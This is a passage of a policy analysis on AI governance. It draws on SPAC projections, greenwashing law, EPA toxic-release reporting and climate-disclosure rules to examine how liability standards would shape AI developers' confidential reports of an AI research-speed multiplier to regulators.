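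*Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) covered 142 SPAC mergers from 2010 to 2020. Over 90% of the private companies gave at least one financial forecast, usually of revenue. Both sides had reasons to favor optimistic forecasts, because the SPAC's sponsors needed its shareholders to approve the merger and the private company wanted a higher price.

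In *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (2022), Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues examined SPAC mergers from 2004 to 2021. About 80% of the companies published projections, which extended four years ahead on average. Of the companies whose revenue the researchers could observe after the merger, only 35% met or beat their projections. According to the Foster School of Business's *SPAC-ulation*, the projections were about three times larger than benchmark performance.

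Companies can miss a forecast without having exaggerated it. If they always published the figure they thought they had an even chance of reaching, about half would miss it. In the online appendix to *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, companies met 42% of 102 forecasts for the following year, which is close enough to half that chance could explain the difference. They met only 21% of 39 forecasts for two years ahead. A result that low would be very unlikely if each company had an even chance, although a bad year for the whole economy could make many companies miss at once.

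The optimism therefore seems to have been greatest in the longer forecasts, which nobody could check until well after shareholders had voted. Sponsors who had done only one SPAC also missed by larger percentages than those who had done several. A sponsor who expects to return to the same investors has a reputation to protect. AI developers would file with the same regulator every quarter, which should discourage some exaggeration, but only if the regulator could eventually tell who had exaggerated.

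It is hard to know how much of this the safe harbor caused. Companies that go public in the traditional way rarely publish forecasts, so there is no good comparison set from similar companies under strict liability. Young companies with little revenue and big plans may also have preferred SPACs for other reasons. The same safe harbor had not made established technology companies' forecasts noticeably less accurate in the 1990s, but those companies had to face the same investors after every missed forecast, while the owners of a private company were mostly trying to sell it once.

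In January 2024 the SEC made the safe harbor unavailable to SPACs and required companies to disclose the main assumptions behind their projections. It regarded a SPAC merger as another way to take a private company public, and thought investors should have similar protection either way. The change can also discourage useful projections. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026) describes a study of investor calls about SPAC mergers, in which about 12% of sentences were forward-looking and most of those were substantive. Such projections can help sophisticated investors judge a growth plan, but they can also sound more certain than they are.

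An AI developer would be more tempted to understate its multiplier to a safety regulator than to overstate it. An understatement would also be harder to detect than a SPAC's optimistic revenue forecast, because the SPAC's actual revenue eventually appeared in its accounts.

### Canada's greenwashing law

Canada tightened its law in June 2024, when Parliament amended the Competition Act to deal with greenwashing (making a product or business seem better for the environment than it is). According to the information company Gnowit, the amendments required an "adequate and proper test" for claims about a product's environmental benefits, and "adequate and proper substantiation" that followed an "internationally recognized methodology" for claims about the environmental benefits of a business as a whole.

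The second standard resembles a reasonable-basis requirement, but it also requires the company to use a recognized method. Parliament did not list which methods qualified, so a company that wanted to say it was on course for net-zero emissions could not be sure which calculation would satisfy a tribunal.

The Pathways Alliance, a group of Canada's largest oil sands producers, had been advertising a plan to capture carbon dioxide and reach net-zero emissions from its operations by 2050. That June, it reacted to the new law almost at once by removing the content from its website and social media. It blamed uncertainty about the law and insisted that its claims had been true.

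This is a clear example of a speaker choosing silence over the risk of being wrong, but it is only one example. The competition authorities were already investigating the alliance's advertising after a complaint by Greenpeace, so it had more reason than most companies to be careful. The alliance also opposed the amendments and may have emptied its website partly in protest. Whether the public lost anything depends on whether the claims were sound, and the law's supporters could reasonably say that it was meant to discourage weak claims.

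According to Burnet, Duckworth & Palmer's *Budget 2025*, the government said in its November 4, 2025 budget that the provisions had made investors less certain and, in some cases, had held back or undone environmental work. It promised to drop the requirement for an internationally recognized method and to stop private parties from bringing greenwashing cases directly to the Competition Tribunal.

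The bill that followed was narrower than promised and became law on March 26, 2026, according to the law firm Osler. Companies no longer have to follow an internationally recognized method, but a claim about a business still needs adequate and proper substantiation. Private parties can no longer bring cases under the provision on business claims. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Bill C-15 proposes amendments to Competition Act*, they can still bring cases over product claims, and can challenge either kind of claim under the general ban on misleading statements.

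Private parties gained the right to sue only in June 2025, and none had brought a greenwashing case by the time of Norton Rose Fulbright's update that November. The prospect of an unclear rule was apparently enough to make the Pathways Alliance remove its content a year before any private party could have sued.

A law on research multipliers could easily repeat the mistake if it required a "recognized" method before the regulator had published a list of acceptable ones. When Canada loosened its law, it fixed the problem by removing the reference to a recognized method instead, and companies must now guess what counts as adequate.

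### From voluntary forecasts to compulsory reports

None of these studies examined confidential reports that companies are legally required to make. An AI developer under a duty to file could not do what the Pathways Alliance did, so findings about how many forecasts companies publish are weak evidence of how many reports developers would file.

Listed American companies file a form called an 8-K to announce important events. Some of its items are compulsory, while others leave managers a good deal of discretion. In Bourveau and colleagues' data, discretionary filings rose by about 8% after states restricted derivative lawsuits, but compulsory filings barely changed. Companies apparently filed what they had to both before and after the restrictions. These figures cover only the number of filings, though, and a company could meet a duty to file while disclosing very little.

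The section of the annual report in which managers discuss the company's results is a closer comparison. American companies must include it but have wide freedom over what to put in it. Bourveau and colleagues found that this section became about 7% longer after the state laws changed. This result draws on 13 states, more than the forecast result, but Donelson and colleagues' objection applies to it too. The longer sections may also be wordier without being more informative. If the effect is real, it suggests that legal risk can affect what companies put in a compulsory report.

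Findings on how precisely companies disclosed are therefore more relevant to developers than findings on how much they disclosed. A developer required to report a multiplier could still choose between "2.0", "1.2 to 3.3" and "substantially faster than last year". After investors sued them, companies gave wider ranges and fewer numbers, and a developer could respond to liability the same way unless the law prescribed the form of the estimate.

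When a listed company's public forecast proves wrong, the share price can move, and thousands of investors may then have a claim. A developer's confidential estimate would not move the price, and normally only the regulator could bring a case over it. Confidentiality would also remove one reason to be vague, since competitors could not read the estimate. Both differences suggest that developers would hold back less than listed companies do. But a regulator can demand internal documents and cause a developer other difficulties, so a developer might fear a displeased regulator more than a large number of shareholders.

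The companies in these studies also chose to forecast. Those least sure of their figures could stay silent, and any that did are missing from the data on ranges and errors. Compulsory reporting would include the developers with the weakest evidence, whose estimates might be much vaguer or less accurate than the voluntary forecasts.

A government also could not expect to settle the question by repeating these studies after its own law took effect, because it would have too few filings. A law that covered five AI developers would produce 20 quarterly filings a year. Bourveau and colleagues had more than 30,000 annual observations and still relied heavily on one state.

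## Pollution and climate reports that accept reasonable estimates

American factories have had to report their toxic pollution every year since 1988, though for many chemicals they have never measured it. California is imposing a similar duty on large companies to report the greenhouse gas emissions of their suppliers and customers. Both duties are more like a compulsory multiplier report than a share offering is, because the company must report, a government office wants the figure, and everyone involved knows it is an estimate.

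### The Toxics Release Inventory

Section 313 of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The inventory covers more than 800 chemicals and chemical categories, according to the EPA training course *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting Advanced Concepts* (2026). A plant in a covered industry with at least ten full-time employees must report on a chemical if it handles more than a threshold amount. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year if the plant makes or processes the chemical and 10,000 pounds if the plant uses it in some other way.

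By July 1 each year, the plant must report how much of the chemical it released into the air, water and land during the previous year. A plant knows how much solvent it bought, but it may not know how much evaporated through leaking valves. The U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* allows it to use "readily available data", such as monitoring results it collects under other laws, and "reasonable estimates" where it has no such data. The plant does not have to take any measurements beyond those that other laws require.

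A senior manager must certify the main reporting form, Form R. Under the regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, the manager certifies that the information is "true and complete" to the best of their knowledge and belief, and that the amounts are "accurate based upon reasonable estimates" the preparer made from the data they had.

This gives "accurate" an unusual meaning. Suppose a plant estimates that it released 4,000 pounds, and an instrument would have shown 6,000. The certificate is still true if the estimate was reasonable given the data the preparer had. The research director could sign the same certification for a multiplier of 2.0, and it would not become false if a later study gave 3.0. But the director could not sign it for a figure that ignored a better study the preparer already had.

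### Stating the basis of each estimate

A plant must also state how it arrived at each figure. EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026) lists six codes for this. A similar list would be easy to write for the AI research multiplier.

| Basis stated on Form R | How the plant got its figure | Rough counterpart for a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Instruments measured the chemical all year | None, because the pace of research without AI never occurred |
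| Periodic monitoring | Staff took occasional samples | A randomized trial on a sample of tasks |
| Mass balance | Staff subtracted the chemical leaving a process from the chemical entering it | Total progress, minus the part explained by more staff and computing power |
| Published emission factor | Staff multiplied the plant's activity by a standard rate | A published formula applied to logs of AI use |
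| Site-specific emission factor | Staff multiplied activity by the plant's own rate | The same formula, with values from the developer's own studies |
| Other | Staff used an engineering calculation or their best judgment | A staff survey or the managers' judgment |

The codes take almost no effort to fill in, and readers can use them to see which figures to be suspicious of. Two managers who guessed a multiplier of 2.0 would have to choose "other", while a developer that had timed 400 tasks could choose a better code. Under ARI's proposal for quarterly filings, the managers would face no penalty for an honest guess, but if they described it as a trial, an inspector could easily prove that they had lied.

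The EPA restricts the use of codes that suggest stronger evidence. A plant may claim monitoring as its basis only if it measured the chemical in the waste, not elsewhere in the factory. A regulator of AI developers would need the same restriction. Otherwise a developer could count lines of code, convert the count into a multiplier by guessing what the code was worth, and call the result a measurement.

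One weakness of the codes is that a plant reports only the method behind the largest part of its estimate. In the EPA's example, a plant calculates 40% of its emissions from test data, 30% by mass balance and 30% from published factors. It reports the whole figure as based on periodic monitoring, although 60% of it came from the other two methods. A multiplier usually combines a measured quantity with an assumed one, so the regulator should ask for the basis of each.

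Mass balance, which the National Academies discussed as a way to get a reference value for checking a reported release, can also be less reliable than it sounds. Suppose a factory buys 1,000,000 pounds of a solvent and ships products containing 990,000 pounds. The calculated release is 10,000 pounds, but if the purchase records could be off by up to 1% in either direction, the true release could be anywhere from zero to 20,000 pounds. Estimates of what AI contributed to a company's progress can have the same problem, because they also depend on subtracting one large, uncertain quantity from another.

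Form R has no field for an interval, but plants may report releases below 1,000 pounds as one of three ranges. For other estimates, the EPA generally does not require more than two significant figures. The middle range runs from 11 to 499 pounds, a factor of about 45, and some public databases display it simply as 250. A reader who sees 250 cannot tell that the plant reported only a range. If a law allowed developers to report multipliers in ranges, officials should keep the ranges when they pass the figures on.

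### Default figures

A plant that lacks its own data can often use a standard figure. One EPA collection contains emission factors for over 200 categories of air pollution source. For chemicals sent to a public sewage works, the EPA supplies default percentages for how much the works destroys and how much escapes. The reporting software applies these percentages automatically if the plant has no better figures.

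Standard methods make reports easier to compare, but they still leave companies considerable freedom. In one of the EPA's worked examples, a plant estimates how much zinc leaves its site in rainwater. It measures the zinc in the runoff, then calculates the volume of water from the rainfall, the area of the site and a coefficient for each type of surface. The EPA gives a range for each coefficient, such as 0.10 to 0.30 for unimproved land. The plant's estimate is 87 pounds of zinc. The lowest coefficients in the EPA's ranges would give about 70 pounds, and the highest about 100. An inspector would need evidence about the site to fault any of these choices.

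Still, a disagreement of 70 to 100 is much smaller than the disagreement among honest estimates of a multiplier. A regulator could similarly reduce disagreement over multipliers by publishing a formula and specifying its uncertain values, such as the exponents for labor and computing power in Greenblatt's model. The resulting multiplier might be wrong, but two developers with identical operations would report the same one.

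Where there is no specific percentage, the EPA lets a plant assume, for most chemicals, that the sewage works destroys the full amount. The plant then has no reason to investigate, because this assumption already makes the reported release as low as possible. For metals and PFAS, a group of very persistent industrial chemicals, the plant must assume that the full amount escapes unless it has better information. This gives it a good reason to investigate, because any evidence that the works destroys some of the chemical will lower the reported release.

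A safety regulator would want the second kind of default for a multiplier. Suppose AI helps with work that used to take up 80% of researchers' time, and the regulator assumes AI makes this work ten times faster unless the developer shows otherwise. By the formula used earlier, the default multiplier is 3.6. A developer that ran a careful study and found the work only twice as fast could report 1.7 instead. This would give it a reason to pay for the study, which the threat of a penalty for errors might not do.

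This works only if the default is higher than most developers' true figures. If AI made a company's work fifty times faster, its true multiplier would be 4.6, but it could still report the default of 3.6. The regulator would need to raise the default as the tools improved, and to require developers to use better data if they already had it. Under a similar EPA rule, a plant may not use emission factors if it has more accurate data.

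### Which errors the EPA penalizes

EPA sorts errors mainly by their cause. Under its *Enforcement Response Policy for Section 313* (2017), the agency generally takes no action when a plant voluntarily revises a figure because of new information or a better procedure that was not available when the plant first reported. The plant should keep records showing that the information was new. A developer that changed its multiplier from 2.0 to 3.0 after a better study would be safe under this policy.

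The same policy lists "data quality errors" for which the EPA may seek a civil penalty, including failing to make a reasonable estimate and failing to use all readily available information. The EPA's 2026 instructions also list omitting a major source of emissions and making an arithmetic or typing error that compromises the report's accuracy. The EPA also singles out errors in release figures where the plant has no records of its calculation and can't explain what went wrong.

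None of these depends on what the plant's managers believed. An innocent typing mistake can bring a penalty, while a reasonable estimate that turns out to be 50% too low does not, even if the estimate misled the public more. The difference makes sense because a plant can prevent typing mistakes by checking its work, but it cannot check an estimate against data that do not exist. The EPA applies something close to strict liability to the parts of a report that a careful filer can get right, and something close to a negligence standard to the rest.

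Someone who intentionally creates false records can still face prosecution under the general criminal statute on false statements to the federal government.

The civil penalties are modest. In the 2017 version of the policy, they ranged from $326 to $40,779 per violation, depending on the seriousness of the error, the quantity of the chemical and the size of the company. The EPA calculates them separately for each chemical, plant and year, so a spreadsheet error could still cost a large company a lot of money. The agency can reduce the penalty for a company that reports its own violation.

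EPA was slow to punish inaccurate figures. Its *EPCRA Enforcement Results* describes an April 2001 settlement with Catalytica Bay View, a California maker of drugs and pesticides, as one of the first such cases in the agency's western region. The company agreed to pay $71,673 over nine allegedly incomplete or inaccurate forms, one late form and eight failures to keep complete records. More than a decade after the first reports, officials still had to decide how large an error must be to deserve a penalty, whether to penalize a plant that reported too much pollution, and what to do if a plant reported the right total but listed the wrong destinations for it.

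A multiplier law should settle the first two questions in advance. It could, for example, ignore arithmetic errors that change the figure by less than 5% and do not move it across a regulatory threshold. It should probably treat overstatements and understatements alike, because a developer that could overstate without penalty could hide a real acceleration by always reporting high figures.

The EPA got much larger corrections from a campaign aimed at companies that had not reported nitrate compounds. Nearly 600 companies agreed to audit more than 1,000 plants and pay penalties totaling just over $1.4 million, or about $2,400 per company. They submitted more than 7,000 new or revised forms covering 420 million pounds of unreported nitrates, and the share of plants reporting nitrates properly rose from 60% to 98%. The campaign is evidence that small, predictable penalties can bring in a lot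 of missing information. It is weaker evidence that they improve accuracy, because most of the improvement seems to have come from plants that had previously not reported their nitrates at all.

The EPA expects estimation methods to improve over time but does not require plants to revise earlier forms when they do. This is sensible for a database that people mostly use to follow long-term pollution, but it would be a poor rule for a multiplier that officials had to act on. If inspections begin at 2.5 and last quarter's reported 2.0 should have been 3.0, the regulator needs to know now. A law could combine the EPA's leniency about revised figures with a duty, like the one in ARI's proposal, to report material changes promptly.

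### Checking the figures against the air

EPA's *TRI Data Quality* lists some of the signs the agency uses to spot suspicious reports, including large changes from one year to the next, identical quantities for more than two years, and figures that differ significantly from those reported to other EPA programs. Another sign is that a plant keeps large quantities of a volatile chemical but reports that little of it reached the air. An agency collecting multipliers could run similar checks at little cost. It might call a developer that had reported exactly 2.0 for nine quarters, or one that had given investors a different figure.

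Checks like these find figures that look odd, but they can miss figures that are plausible and wrong. Outsiders can test the inventory, unlike a multiplier, because chemicals released into the air can be measured. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared plants' reported air emissions with concentrations recorded by EPA monitors. Plants had reported large reductions, but the monitors did not always show similar ones.

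Monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic and from plants too small to report, so a mismatch does not prove that any particular plant was wrong. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore used a second test that does not require matching reports to monitor readings. Under Benford's law, the first digit in many datasets that span a wide range is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. Numbers that people make up tend not to follow this pattern. For lead and nitric acid, the monitors' readings had the expected kind of pattern, but the plants' reports did not. They concluded that plants were not accurately estimating their emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals.

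An odd pattern of digits can have innocent causes, such as rounding or copying last year's figure, so it is better evidence of carelessness than of fraud. Which of the two it was may not matter much to people who rely on the figures. If a plant's estimate falls because it adopted a new emission factor, the public sees an improvement even though the air is no cleaner.

*Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) found that lead reports became more accurate after the EPA lowered the reporting threshold in 2001. The EPA lowered the threshold, which is now 100 pounds, because it had concluded that lead persists in the environment and builds up in living things. The study applied Benford's law to reports from before and after the change, and the digits in the later reports were closer to the pattern the law predicts. Punishment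 had little to do with the improvement, since the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently both fallen.

Zahran and colleagues suggest that the new requirements led companies to invest in tracking lead, and that growing public concern about lead may also have helped. If so, a regulator might get better estimates by prescribing what developers must record than by raising the penalty for errors. But the lower threshold also brought in plants handling much smaller quantities. Numbers with a wider spread tend to fit Benford's law better, so the fit could have improved somewhat even if no plant became more careful.

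Direct measurements of methane, a greenhouse gas, have revealed a more serious weakness in standard factors. Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain*, used measurements at oil and gas sites to estimate national emissions for 2015. Their total was about 60% higher than the EPA's inventory, which relied heavily on standard rates for each type of equipment. They thought the usual methods missed gas that escaped when equipment malfunctioned. The study tested a national inventory, not individual companies' reports, but companies that all use the same factor can also report figures that agree with one another and are all too low.

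The same could happen if a regulator set a fixed formula for the multiplier. Five developers might report figures between 1.8 and 2.2 for years while the true multipliers climbed past 3, because the formula left out some new way of using AI. No one could discover this from the digits, because Benford's law doesn't work for numbers that nearly all lie between 1 and 4, and five developers would supply too few numbers anyway. A regulator would have to pay for occasional close studies, like METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, and adjust the formula when its results differed from theirs.

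### California's rule for emissions that belong to someone else

Companies usually divide their greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 comes from what a company itself burns or releases, Scope 2 from generating the energy it buys, and Scope 3 from its suppliers, customers and other business relationships. California's SB 253, enacted in 2023, requires companies that do business in the state and have over $1 billion in annual revenue to report all three. Reporting begins in 2026 for Scopes 1 and 2 and in 2027 for Scope 3.

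Scope 3 is often the largest part of the total and nearly always the least certain. Suppose a carmaker buys 10,000 tons of steel. If steel made from ore causes 2 tons of carbon dioxide per ton and steel made from scrap causes 0.5, the purchase caused between 5,000 and 20,000 tons. A carmaker that doesn't know which furnaces its suppliers used may apply an industry average of 1.5 and report 15,000. If it then switches entirely to scrap steel, the true figure falls to 5,000, but an estimate based on the average stays at 15,000. The carmaker must also estimate how far its customers will drive the cars over the next fifteen years.

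The act deals with this partly by requiring companies to follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of accounting standards, and by expressly allowing industry averages and proxy data for Scope 3. So a company that uses the 1.5 can at least argue that it did what the legislature asked. Canada's greenwashing law, by contrast, required a recognized method without listing any.

Under SB 253, a company also owes no penalty for a misstatement about Scope 3 if it had a reasonable basis for the figure and disclosed it in good faith. California's AI law, SB 53, uses nearly the same test, but SB 253 applies it only to Scope 3. For Scopes 1 and 2, which a company can mostly work out from fuel and electricity bills, good faith only counts in the company's favor when the state sets the penalty. The legislature gave the strongest protection to the figures that are hardest to get right. An AI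 reporting law could divide a filing in the same way, protecting the multiplier and applying a stricter rule to the share of computing power used by autonomous AI work.

SB 253 gives companies more protection between 2027 and 2030, when the state may penalize them over Scope 3 only for failing to file. The wording leaves some doubt about whether 2030 is included. A company that filed a Scope 3 figure it knew to be false during this period would owe no penalty under SB 253, though it might be liable under other laws against deception. After that, a company's main defense is that it had a reasonable basis for its figures and disclosed them in good faith. The maximum penalty is $500,000 a year.

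A grace period of this kind gets companies to start reporting before anyone knows how to do it well. The drawback is that early figures may be worthless, since a company could satisfy the duty with a number that nobody there believed. That risk is tolerable for climate reports because they are public, so investors, journalists and rival companies can compare carmakers and question one that reports unusually low emissions from its steel. They could not check a confidential multiplier this way. If a developer reported a multiplier of 1.2 while believing it was 3.0, and the law penalized only failure to file, the regulator could discover the lie and still be unable to punish it. A better grace period for AI developers would excuse careless estimates but still let the regulator punish a developer for reporting a number it did not believe.

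California has also been somewhat lenient about the first reports. The California Air Resources Board, which runs the program, announced in December 2024 that it would not penalize incomplete reports in the first year if companies tried in good faith to keep the relevant data they already had. Meeting this condition takes little effort, and it leaves the state with data to examine later. In February 2026 the board approved initial rules, which mostly covered definitions, fees and an August 10 deadline for reporting Scopes 1 and 2. It left the details of Scope 3 for later.

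Business groups have challenged SB 253 in court as a violation of free speech. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked a companion law on climate-related financial risks while it considered the case, but it declined to block SB 253. A developer might similarly challenge a law that forced it to publish a multiplier, but its case would probably be weaker if the law required only a confidential filing.

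### Australia's protection with an end date

A 2024 Australian law requires large companies to publish annual climate reports, starting with financial years that began in January 2025, and limits who can sue over the uncertain parts. For financial years that begin before the end of 2027, private parties cannot sue over a company's statements in its report about its Scope 3 emissions, its plans to lower emissions, or its analysis of how it would fare in different climate scenarios. For financial years that began in 2025, the protection also covered other forward-looking statements about climate.

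The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the corporate regulator, can still sue during this period, and prosecutors can still bring criminal cases. Australia therefore kept a penalty for lying, which California suspended for Scope 3. It protected companies from lawsuits by shareholders and campaign groups over doubtful figures before anyone had settled how to calculate them. The protection generally covers only statements in the report, so a company that repeats its Scope 3 figure in an advertisement faces the usual legal risk.

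This would do little for a developer that filed its multiplier confidentially, because only the regulator would see the figure, and the regulator could still sue. It would matter more if the law required a public summary, because investors might otherwise sue a listed company over a number that it published only because it had to.

The end date is the more useful idea. A permanent safe harbor gives companies little reason to improve, while a harsh rule from the first day punishes them for the whole field's immaturity. With a temporary safe harbor, companies know roughly how long they have to set up proper records. The protection depends on the year a report covers, so a report for 2026 stays protected after 2027. Otherwise, a cautious company would write every early report as though it were unprotected.

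But if legal protection ends on a fixed date, it can end before some companies need it. Australia is phasing in reporting, starting with the largest companies, and the last group starts with financial years that begin in July 2027. Under the reporting standards, each company may leave out Scope 3 in its first year. A company in the last group whose financial year begins in July will therefore make its first compulsory Scope 3 estimate for the year that begins in July 2028, after the protection for such estimates has ended. The smallest companies, which have the least experience, get no benefit from it. Measuring the protection period from each company's first report would have avoided this. It would also suit AI developers, since new ones may cross the size threshold in any year.

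Leaving the end date to officials has its own drawback, because an agency that has to write a new rule before it can tighten the standard may take years or never do it. When Congress added PFAS to the Toxics Release Inventory in fiscal year 2020, plants could at first report small releases as ranges and ignore low concentrations in mixtures. According to the EPA training course, the agency ended these allowances with a rule that it published in October 2023 and applied from the 2024 reporting year.

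Three years of protection for poor estimates would be a long time for AI. The length of tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, and at that rate it would grow about 500-fold before the protection ended. Lawmakers might most need good estimates during those years.

Scope 3 estimates are uncertain mainly because companies lack information that somebody could collect. The steelmaker knows which furnace it used, and as more suppliers measure their own emissions, the carmaker can replace the industry average with real data. Some of the uncertainty in a multiplier will also shrink as developers keep better records. But some will remain, because nobody knows how fast a company would have progressed without AI.

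A legislature could therefore let protection from liability expire for some errors and keep it for others. In a developer's first year, it might excuse any honest estimate with a stated basis, including a guess by two managers. After that, it could require a prescribed method and complete records, and treat a failure to meet either requirement as the EPA treats a missing calculation. It would still excuse a developer that met both requirements and reported 2.0 when a later study gave 3.0. These requirements should take effect only once the regulator has published the method.

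## How strict liability would change what a developer reports and measures

A legislature could refuse such excuses and punish every multiplier that proves wrong, however honest and careful the developer was. To see how a developer would respond, we can return to the research director, whose best estimate for last quarter is 2.0 and who sees a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 1.2 and 3.3. As before, this uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.31 in the natural logarithm. We assume for now that officials eventually learn the true figure and fine the developer $1 million if the certified figure was more than 10% off.

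Under strict liability, a developer that honestly certified a figure of 2.0 would be fined about three times in four, and no other single figure would noticeably reduce that risk. To pay less, the developer would have to report something vaguer, shift its figure towards the error with the smaller fine if the penalties were unequal, or avoid having a figure at all.

### Vaguer figures

If the law let the developer file a range and fined it only when the true value fell outside, an honest 90% interval would lead to a fine for one quarterly filing in ten. The chance of at least one fine in a year would be about 34%, if the errors were independent. By widening the range to 0.9–4.4, the director could be 99% sure of covering the true value and cut that yearly chance to about 4%.

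A range of 0.9 to 4.4 covers everything from AI slightly slowing the research to AI more than quadrupling its pace. An official who must begin inspections at 2.5 would learn almost nothing from it. A law that punished developers only when the true value fell outside their reported range would also accept a range of 0.5 to 20.

In June 2026, Pao and colleagues at the law firm Cooley advised companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public and suggested checking investor statements for words such as "all", "every" and "fully". They warned that such words can turn a general message into a testable claim, whereas courts often treat general statements about safety or responsible governance as puffery.

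The March 2025 ruling in the General Motors and Cruise case let investors sue over the term "Level 4" but mostly not over "fully driverless", which shows how much wording can matter. According to the opinion in FindLaw's *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, the investors alleged that Cruise workers had to help the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. This did not make "fully driverless" false, since the cars still had no safety driver. But a Level 4 car must do all the driving within its set conditions and bring itself to a stable stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that remote operators took control 2% to 4% of the time and that the cars often got stranded in traffic, and the judge found that these allegations plausibly showed "Level 4" to be false.

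Plain wording does not always protect a developer from liability. A Cruise executive said that the cars drove with "the human out of the loop", and the judge held that investors could take this to mean that no human helped at all. But the investors failed in their challenge to the claim that the cars were "safer than a human driver", because they gave no figures on how human drivers perform. A multiplier is also a comparison, so anyone trying to prove it false has to say how fast the research would have gone without AI, and strict liability does not remove that burden.

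Strict liability would have changed the outcome for some defendants. Three General Motors executives had also called the cars Level 4, and the judge dismissed the claims over those statements because nothing suggested that the executives knew, or should have known, that they were false. If ignorance had been no defense, an executive without an engineer's knowledge of the cars would have been wise not to call them Level 4. In February 2026 the judge released General Motors and its executives from the remaining claims because Cruise's executives had made the statements at issue, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). The case was still going in June, when Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al* reported that the investors had asked to proceed as a class.

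### Shading towards the cheaper error

A law could prevent vagueness by requiring a single number. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the size of the error, but understating the multiplier costs a for each unit of error and overstating it costs b. If the director raises the reported figure slightly, the developer saves a whenever the true value is higher and loses b whenever it is lower. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at the figure where

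probability that the true value is lower = a / (a + b).

If understating and overstating cost the same, the director reports the median, 2.0. If understating costs four times as much as overstating, the director minimizes the expected cost by reporting the 80th percentile, 2.6. If overstating costs four times as much as understating, the best report is the 20th percentile, 1.5.

Safety regulators mostly worry about understatement and investors about overstatement. A lawyer who recommended a "conservative" figure would therefore mean a high one in a safety filing, something like 2.6, and a low one in a prospectus, something like 1.5.

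A developer that followed both pieces of advice would give two figures and believe neither. It would be in trouble if anyone compared the documents, because each figure would be evidence that it did not believe the other. Pao and colleagues report that the court in the Cruise case made a similar comparison, using what regulators had learned about a crash to test what Cruise had told the public.

If the developer has to give everyone the same number, it faces both sets of penalties. If the two sets are equally severe, the biases cancel and the director reports 2.0. But if the investors' penalties are ten times as large, the combined penalty is 14 for understating and 41 for overstating, so the figure with the lowest expected penalty is the 25th percentile, about 1.6. The real imbalance could be far greater, given the damages that can follow a share offering. A listed developer would then tend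 to give safety officials a figure that was too low.

Shading also makes figures harder to compare. A rival with the same best estimate of 2.0 but half the uncertainty would report 2.3 where the director reports 2.6. If the director later halved the uncertainty with a better study, the reported figure would fall from 2.6 to 2.3, and officials might think that research had slowed down. A bare 2.6 is neither honest nor useful, but the director could make it both, and avoid this confusion, with a simple label such as "We see an 80% chance that the multiplier was below 2.6."

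### Choosing not to measure

A reporting law might require a developer to report only what it has measured, as SB 53 does with its summaries of "any assessment", or it might require the developer to measure the multiplier and report it. Strict liability discourages measurement mainly under the first kind of law.

Suppose a study would cost the developer $1 million and be worth $2 million in better planning. The developer sees a one-in-four chance that the result will exceed 2.5 and lead to inspections costing it $3 million. If the law excuses honest errors, the study has an expected gain of $250,000. Under strict liability, the developer also faces a three-in-four chance of a $1 million fine for reporting a figure that is more than 10% off, which turns the gain into an expected loss of $500,000. If it doesn't run the study, it has no figure to report and avoids both the inspections and the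 fine.

If the law requires a study and the penalty for skipping it is large enough, the developer cannot save money by skipping it. Strict liability may even encourage the developer to do the study properly. A guess twice as uncertain as the director's study will be more than 10% off about 87% of the time, compared with 74% for the study.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, studied the underlying problem in markets by modeling people who can pay to learn what something is worth before they trade it. Sellers who may hide bad results investigate too much, because they can benefit from good results without disclosing bad ones. Shavell concluded that requiring sellers to disclose what they find is socially desirable. Buyers, however, may need to be free to keep quiet, because otherwise they might not investigate.

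In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model a firm that knows only the average risk of products like its own, but can pay to learn how dangerous its own product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good news and hides bad news. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether the firm is hiding something or never looked. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm can't hide bad news, so it has less to gain from research and spends less on it. Mandatory disclosure may therefore leave the public better or worse off, depending on whether the public gains more from seeing the bad news than it loses from the reduced research.

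The results differ partly because of who benefits from the information. In Shavell's model, the seller has all the bargaining power and can charge for the value the information adds to the property, while the manufacturers in Polinsky and Shavell's model usually capture only some of the benefit. An AI developer that files a confidential multiplier captures almost none of what the regulator gains, so Polinsky and Shavell's less comfortable result is probably the better guide.

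Shavell's result also depends on the seller and buyer starting with the same information. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, consider a seller who has lived in a house for ten years and suspects that there is water under the foundations. A surveyor could find out, and an owner who knew about the water could fix it. But if the seller has to disclose the surveyor's findings, a seller who expects bad news may not hire one, hoping that buyers will assume the house is average. A developer whose engineers already suspect that AI has doubled the pace of research is in a similar position. This is a problem for safety regulators, who need the bad news in order to act.

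Chemical companies have faced this choice. *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) found that no toxicity research was available for over 80% of the chemicals in commerce. People who sued a manufacturer had to prove that its product had caused their illness, and the manufacturer was usually the only one likely to pay for the necessary research. It could generally avoid liability by not doing that research, which might produce the evidence its opponents needed.

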